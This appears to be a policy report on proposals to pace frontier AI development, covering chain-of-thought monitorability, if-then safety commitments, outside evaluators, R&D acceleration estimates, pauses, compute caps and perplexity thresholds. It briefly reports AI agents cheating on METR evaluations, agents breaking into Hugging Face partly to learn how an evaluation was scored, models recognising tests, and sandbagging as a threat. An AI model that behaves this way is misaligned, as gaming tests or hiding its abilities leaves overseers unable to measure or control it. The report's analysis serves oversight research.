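OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal. It says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a common condition would hold back its rivals as well. The proposal is also vague. Pachocki suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as one possible milestone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But neither he nor the company has specified a passing score, and OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would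 do.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the evidence a company would need to base a safety case on a model's written reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company would have to show that the reasoning was still monitorable, and that the model could not cause a catastrophe without it. Showing the second would require separate tests of what the model can do when it writes no reasoning.

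### Would a condition penalise better architectures?

Astra is a good example for critics of such a condition. Part of the model uses a "looped" design, which sends information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied to critics of the design that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A rule requiring readable reasoning could still stop other developers from using a design that needs much less computing power.

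A company could meet the condition without making its model's reasoning readable. OpenAI says the standards should accommodate different technical approaches, and a regulator could test whether monitors catch violations, regardless of what data they use. A company with a looped model could monitor its internal activity, or train a second model to translate that activity into text. Neither method has been shown to be reliable enough, so in practice the condition would probably delay such models. That delay seems acceptable at the frontier, where the savings from a looped design would otherwise help to build more capable models that nobody could supervise. Companies could still use the design freely in less capable models, which would fall below the threshold.

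The other main objection is that nobody can measure monitorability consistently across companies. Even OpenAI's figures for how well Astra and the model it tested in March control their reasoning are not directly comparable, because they come from reasoning of different lengths. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites research showing that how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor depends on the monitor's ability and on whether the monitor can see the original prompt.

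A common test would deal with much of this. The study behind OpenAI's March figures gave the same kinds of instruction to more than 13 models from several companies. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a shared prompt that any capable model can use to score how legible reasoning is and how much of the relevant thinking it covers. But these scores measure monitorability only indirectly. To check whether a company meets a condition, an assessor should use the same tasks and monitor for every company and count the violations that the monitor misses.

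Suppose the rule allowed a monitor to miss no more than 1% of serious violations. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of catching all of 300 independent violations would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a monitor caught all 300 violations in a test, an assessor could be about 95% confident that its miss rate was below 1%. The rule would also need a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would otherwise pass. Running 300 tests is affordable, but making them realistic is harder, because a well-behaved model commits few violations unless someone tells it to, and it may behave differently under instruction than it would by itself.

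Assessors' access to the reasoning may be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. Models from the same family may miss the same problems. A law that made monitorability a condition would therefore have to give assessors the raw reasoning and let them choose the monitor.

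## Can evaluations decide when a model must be held back?

OpenAI's proposal to make monitorability a condition for building stronger models is a new version of an older idea. In 2023 METR suggested that AI companies should test their models for dangerous abilities and say in advance what they would do if they found any. People in the field call these if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the company must have Y in place, and it must hold the model back until Y is ready.

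At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies published by December 2025. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development, although some companies have since weakened their promises to stop.

### How does a threat lead to a safeguard?

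A company starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company works out what an AI would need to be able to do for the catastrophe to happen, and sets that ability as the threshold. It then tests new AI models against the threshold and adds safeguards if a model reaches it.

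OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
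| Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat with no human involved | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

Suppose a new model answers hard laboratory questions better than most virologists do, and novices who use it in a trial get further with a harmless virus than novices who don't. OpenAI would have to decide whether that counts as meaningful help. If so, it could not release the model until it had, for example, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, set up a monitor to catch any it failed to refuse, and tested whether determined users could get past both safeguards. OpenAI could keep developing the model in the meantime, as long as it had suitable security, because only the Critical level can hold back development.

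The hardest step is deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI puts no number on "meaningful" or on the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it judges both for its own product. The EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so there is always another threshold to test against. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely more than most on benchmark scores. Scores leave less room for argument, but a model can do well on biology questions without being much use in a laboratory.

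### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. The groups were about equal in size. In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group.

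This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), though none of these differences was statistically significant.

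The trial also doesn't quite show whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold, because that threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021 and the control group had the internet of 2025. A company can't run a trial like this for every release, because novices need weeks in a laboratory. By the time the results came out, companies had replaced the models. For most decisions, companies have to rely on quicker tests and guess how the scores would carry over to real laboratory work.

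### What if a model outgrows the test?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long people take on the tasks that a model completes half the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. An attacker who can keep trying may need only a 50% success rate, while someone who wants a model to run a research project unattended needs a much higher one.

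By June 2026 the measurement was becoming unreliable. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which it cheated count as failures, and at over 270 hours if they count as successes. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. Whether Sol exceeded a regulatory threshold of 40 hours would therefore have depended on how those runs were scored. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

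If evaluators count cheating as failure, the score measures how much a model can do without cheating. But a model that breaks into a grading system has shown a dangerous ability, even if it never solved the problem. Regulators should ask for the rate of cheating as a separate result, because no single score can convey both.

Longer tasks would help with the other problem, but they are expensive. A 270-hour task takes a person almost seven weeks of full-time work, and METR would need several people to try each one to get a decent estimate. Models may improve faster than anyone can write and time the tasks.

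### Do models behave differently in tests?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting something artificial in about 13% of scenarios in Anthropic's automated tests in 2025, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. In one conversation it told the testers that it thought they were testing it. The rate depends on the scenario and was much higher in the blackmail test that Gurnee and colleagues later ran on the same model.

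Recognising the test seemed to improve the model's behaviour in that case, but models that recognise a test don't always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were in an evaluation, and they broke in partly to find out how it was scored.

The worst case for an if-then policy is a model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a capability test. Its score would stay below the threshold, so the company would never add the safeguards. To guard against underestimates, seven of the twelve policies METR compared commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities, for instance by giving it better tools or extra training before the test. This helps when a model underperforms unintentionally, but no evaluator can be sure it works on a model that is hiding its abilities.

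### Who does the testing?

Companies run most of these tests themselves, but government institutes have also tested models. In November 2024 the US and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The tests took place under voluntary agreements, so neither institute could have stopped the release.

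Illinois and California have passed laws that give licensed auditors a role. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, which is easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. But an audit can only be as strict as the standard it applies, and many thresholds in company policies are too vague to audit. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, as in financial accounting.

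Embedding evaluators in a company gives them more access to its work. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

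Earlier reviewers had much weaker terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days after the announcement but had begun under the old arrangement. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing. Other evaluators still work under similar restrictions. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

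"Employee-level" also overstates METR's access. The six evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The lack of routine access to architecture is a significant gap, since the dispute over Astra's looped design showed that architecture can affect how well anyone can oversee a model.

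Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would still rather have the six than have none. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiner. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access and computing credits from the companies.

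### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's progress?

METR's most important finding about Anthropic came from a separate project that ran from August 12 to October 29. The project examined the acceleration of AI research, one of the three dangers that company policies most often cover, so it was a rare outside check on whether a company had crossed one of its own thresholds.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with the estimate.

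The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic builds from its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at

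1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate.

The index could exaggerate the change because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. METR also had other evidence, including about 15 interviews and internal figures on training. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public has to trust METR's account of much of it.

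Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the second would also justify hiding almost anything about an acceleration, so it matters that the embedded team has narrower redaction rules.

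Anthropic's published figures are lower than METR's but within METR's interval. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Those models do much of the research, so estimates based on public models will tend to lag behind.

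Anthropic's August risk report is harder to defend. The public version said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

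The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the report seems to have used a factor of 2 as that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra personally thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

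In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

Staff surveys remain a poor guide. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such a gain, about 40 times, would do much more than double progress. The later figures suggest that this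 objection was right, and that the surveys led Anthropic to believe the threshold was further away than it was.

### What does the White House Accord add?

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

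On December 3 the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out, according to CNA (2026):

- By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for making sure that its models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent board committee should meet to review its compliance.

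The commitment on the board committee is the weakest of these, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet on time. The Accord would still spread outside auditing to companies that have done little of it. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published dates include no threshold at which an auditor could hold a model back.

### Should progress depend on proving that a model is safe?

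An if-then policy sets out when a company needs safeguards, and a safety case has to show that those safeguards are good enough. The company can argue that its model cannot cause the harm, that its safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not try. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The other two depend on monitoring and on evidence about the model's motives, which are less reliable.

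Long arguments also accumulate doubt. Suppose a safety case rests on five separate claims that must all be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the assessor should be

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77% sure of the conclusion. That is a poor standard for preventing a catastrophe. A company can do better with safeguards that back each other up, so that the case survives if one claim turns out to be false.

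Anthropic now wants the pace of AI development to depend partly on evidence of safety, as OpenAI does in its November 30 proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers behave, including how they test their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong.

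If Amodei is right about that, requiring companies to prove their models are safe is attractive because it would let careful developers continue, stop careless ones, and give all of them a reason to spend money on safety research. The requirement also suits Anthropic and OpenAI, which presumably expect to meet it.

In one proposed scheme, outside auditors assess a company's safety case before it deploys a model. If the case doesn't convince them, development stops until the company has dealt with their concerns. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Alek Westover (2026) says he thinks this scheme would fail if companies adopted it now.

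He argues first that the scheme would act too late. Even a perfect test of whether a model would cause harm when deployed would miss the danger that somebody steals the model or the methods behind it. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, and a sudden stop would leave little time to negotiate an international agreement. A company that feared failing might avoid releasing its best models or running risky tests on them, so the public would know less about them.

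The events of 2026 support his point about timing. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, nearly four months later. If progress had doubled in speed, that delay equaled almost eight months of progress at the old rate. A safety case at release would also have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But these problems come partly from when the check happens. A law could require a safety case that covers theft before internal use. OpenAI's proposal already applies before a developer passes a threshold, whether or not the developer plans a release.

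Westover's second argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to let the work continue. He expects auditors to approve unsafe models as a result.

METR's reviews are some evidence against this, because METR twice disagreed in public with a company that controlled its access. But METR could not stop anything by disagreeing. An auditor with the power to halt Anthropic's research in November, just before what might have been the largest share offering ever, would have faced much more pressure than METR did.

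Westover's prediction that unsafe models would pass also has a gap, because it depends on auditors giving in. If nobody can make a convincing case, a strict auditor would refuse every dangerous model, causing a halt. Westover lists this as a lesser worry, since a long halt might let an adversary get ahead. A law could make auditors less likely to give in by having the government choose and pay them, and by treating an inconclusive case as a failed one. It could not remove all the pressure on them, because officials also want their country to stay ahead.

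Westover prefers to start with limits that don't require anyone to judge a particular model, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, or a waiting period before they can use new models in that research. Such limits are easier to write into law, but they would slow safe work as well as dangerous work. He would still use risk assessments to help decide the pace. Amodei's outline also includes speed limits, so it differs from the scheme Westover criticizes, which relies only on evaluating models.

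They still disagree about whether the case for slowing down is already strong enough to stop relying on judgements about each new model. Westover's position fits the state of testing better. Evaluators could not estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities to within a factor of 20, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold months after Anthropic may have crossed it. Safety cases would be more useful as a condition on top of a fixed limit, because a mistaken approval would then do less damage.

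## What exactly would a pause stop, and for how long?

Westover prefers two limits, a cap on computing power for AI research and a waiting period for new models. Each would stop one part of AI development and let the rest continue. People use the word "pause" for measures like these and for much broader ones, so two supporters of a pause may want very different things. Opponents can also favor measures close to what some supporters want. Amodei rejects pausing AI development, but he wants to slow it down, partly by making companies wait two or three months before using a new model in their AI research.

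Existing AI would normally stay available during a pause. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. A Semafor columnist argues in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that today's models could drive years of economic growth if the industry built enough data centres to run them.

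ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count delaying a model's public release as pacing, because a company that holds a model back can keep training stronger ones. To slow AI progress, a rule has to stop some of the work inside the company.

A pause proposal needs to specify which activity stops, what triggers the stop, what is exempt, how long the pause lasts and what has to happen before it ends. The best-known proposals differ widely on these points, and most leave at least one open.

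| Proposal | Activity stopped | Trigger | Exemptions | Length | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | None, starts at once | Other AI development | At least six months | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None, starts at once | AI below that level | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
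| Ceiling on training compute | Training runs above a FLOP limit | A run that would pass the limit | Smaller runs | Until regulators change the limit | Varies |
| Cap on capabilities research | Research above a set share of a company's compute | A start date | Serving customers, safety research | Open-ended | A more durable policy |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | Older models, other uses of the new one | 60 to 90 days at first | The period runs out |
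| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Developing models beyond a set level | A model that reaches the level | Work below the level | Open-ended | Sufficient safeguards |

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, and said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

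The letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but it did not explain how to tell which models those were. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, which could have served as a rough substitute. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, but the letter did not make resuming training conditional on finishing them. No leading company announced a pause in response.

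The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organised in October 2025, has the opposite strengths. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform all people at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports doing so. These conditions are demanding, and the ban would have no expiry date.

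It is hard to know which work to stop. A company could build one stronger model after another and say each time that the next one would not be superintelligent. By the time everyone agreed that a model was superintelligent, the ban would already have failed. The Statement was a short declaration of principle and can't fairly be expected to contain a full set of rules, but a law would need a limit that applies well before superintelligence. The draft agreement from MIRI, Barnett and Scher's institute, is one attempt to set such limits.

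### Why stopping pretraining is not enough

The simplest way to turn these calls into a rule would be to ban pretraining, since officials could tell fairly easily whether it was happening. But a company could still train its existing models further with reinforcement learning, test new algorithms in thousands of small experiments, and use its best model to write code and design those experiments. It could use the chips it had reserved for pretraining to do all of this.

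Some improvements need no training. A developer can give a model better tools, let it work on a problem for longer, or have many copies share the work, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

If Zvi Mowshowitz is right, a rule that froze pretraining at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress that followed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's measure of pretraining. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly a measurement artifact.

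### A ceiling on training compute

A FLOP ceiling can cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as SB 53's threshold does. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" built around such a ceiling. They prefer a ceiling to tests for dangerous capabilities because it is objective, applies before the model exists and doesn't depend on testers anticipating every danger.

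They mention two figures that appear in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a single training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of chips. These limits do different jobs. A cluster at the second limit, running at full speed, would reach the first in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. If it ran for 90 days, it would perform almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations. A limit on the size of clusters therefore makes a large training run slower, but only a limit on the run itself forbids it.

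As algorithms improve, any fixed ceiling on training compute allows more capable models. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount. To keep models at the level that 10²⁶ FLOP can produce today, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to lower the ceiling when a model matches the earlier best on a broad set of tests using less compute.

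So the ceiling depends partly on capability tests. These tests only have to show how efficient training has become, which is easier than showing whether a particular model is safe. The bigger weakness is that a ceiling on each run doesn't limit the total amount of research. A company could run any number of experiments below the ceiling, which would help it find better algorithms that make the ceiling out of date.

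### A cap on capabilities research

A cap on a company's total research compute would close much of that gap. Larsen and Dean (2026) set out a detailed version for the AI Futures Project in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They suggest that, starting in January 2027, a company use no more than 15% of its compute to make AI more capable.

In one example, a company before the cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Safeguards against misuse and research that doesn't improve capabilities get 4% each, and much of the rest is idle. When capabilities research is limited to about 20%, the share for serving customers rises to 51%, and safeguards and other research get 11% each. The company keeps all its chips and can still earn money from them.

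The hard part is deciding which work counts toward the cap. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, using AI internally to help with either, and answering customers if the company later trains on the answers. They admit they can't define the category precisely. Suppose a team trains a coding model to stop faking test results. The model becomes more honest but also more useful to paying customers, so under a broad definition the work uses up part of the cap. A narrow definition would protect this safety work but give companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research.

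*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier post from the same group, suggests a way around the problem. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little by hiding valuable capabilities research there. The drawback is that rivals and foreign governments could also read the research, which is a good reason for the limited exceptions the group allows.

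They also describe a full pause that needs only one number. As a stopgap, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers for a short time. This would be easy to explain and would cover reinforcement learning, experiments and internal use. Taken literally, it would also stop the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for.

A softer alternative would make research more expensive as it grows. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a hard cap on total research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. A separate ceiling on each training run would make evasion harder. The tax would address harms that grow gradually as AI improves, and the cap would address sudden ones, such as losing control of a model. A company with enough money could pay the tax and continue, so preventing a catastrophe would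 depend mainly on the cap.

### A waiting period

A waiting period limits how soon AI can help to build better AI. Amodei's November essay, quoted at length in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), describes an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable frontier model could not be used to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

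If a company finished training such a model on March 1, 2027, it could begin using the model for capabilities research on April 30 under a 60-day period, or on May 30 under a 90-day period. Meanwhile, its researchers could use the previous model, and evaluators could study the new one before it influenced its successor. The company could also sell the new model, unless another rule prevented it. But it would have to stop customers from using the model to build rival frontier models, since otherwise it would be the only developer unable to benefit.

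The word "significantly" creates a loophole. A company could improve its model a little every few weeks and claim that no single version was significantly better than the last. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because it has no natural end point. The regulator would need to compare each version with the last one that had completed its wait, so that small improvements were counted together.

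In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, with companies using only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They hoped this would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims.

### Capability thresholds and perplexity

Compute caps and waiting periods limit what goes into AI development. A capability threshold applies to the resulting model, so it still works if somebody finds a way to train with far less compute. Developers need a capability measure that covers every company and doesn't become outdated within months. Pachocki proposed one on November 22, 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

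Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The score depends only on the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

Suppose a model reads a four-token text and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Its log-perplexity is

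(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80.

The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the second token a probability of 0.4 and does no better on the others, its log-perplexity is about 0.69.

Differences of this size seem to matter a great deal. On OpenAI's main test set, which comes from its internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could conceivably produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring research would keep up.

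He acknowledges several problems with using perplexity to decide where developers should stop until monitoring improves:

- Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Written reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

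The average also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If another company split the same four-token text into eight tokens, and its model gave the whole text the same probability, the average would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 without the model being any better. Microsoft avoided this by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text, which would make the number of tokens irrelevant. Companies would still need a shared test set that nobody could train on.

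Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, but says that perplexity misses at least half of what matters because it measures only pretraining. This is the most serious objection to using it as a limit. A company that reached the limit could keep the same base model and improve it through reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI seems to have done from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and a limit would have to rely heavily on those.

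Perplexity would be more useful as an early warning. A developer can measure it repeatedly during a training run and stop the run at an agreed score, before anyone has drawn out the model's full abilities. But somebody has to choose the score, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be.

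OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI surpasses people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. This goes further than requiring a safety case, because a company could prove that its model was aligned and still have to stop.

Regulators could instead set a limit on risk itself. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. That sounds strict, but a company just under the limit for a year would create a total risk of about

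1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

No assessor can estimate such a risk accurately today. The group thinks a risk limit would be ideal if governments could implement it well, but recommends simpler measures first.

### How much time would each measure buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several of these measures would delay dangerous AI, using a simulation in which progress depends on computing power, human researchers and the help AI gives them. In the table, "full automation of AI research" means AI that matches the best human researchers, and "most office work" means AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

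| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to rapid self-improvement | A rough estimate, no range given |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to most office work | High; these are medians of wide distributions |
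| 14-day waiting period | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to most office work | Medians |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | All other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Median, probably slightly too low |

Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, and a six-week delay to a pretraining run is another of its voluntary steps.

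Delaying pretraining has a small effect because the company's researchers keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, so the delayed run produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself, though researchers still have the previous model and lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them. That loss grows as AI does more of the work, which presumably explains why the estimated delay is longer for the later milestone.

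The effect of a compute cap is easier to see in a simplified version of the model. Suppose a company cuts its research compute by a factor of ten. Progress at first becomes ten times slower, because the company is doing a tenth as much training. It then partly recovers as researchers find better algorithms. The lasting slowdown is

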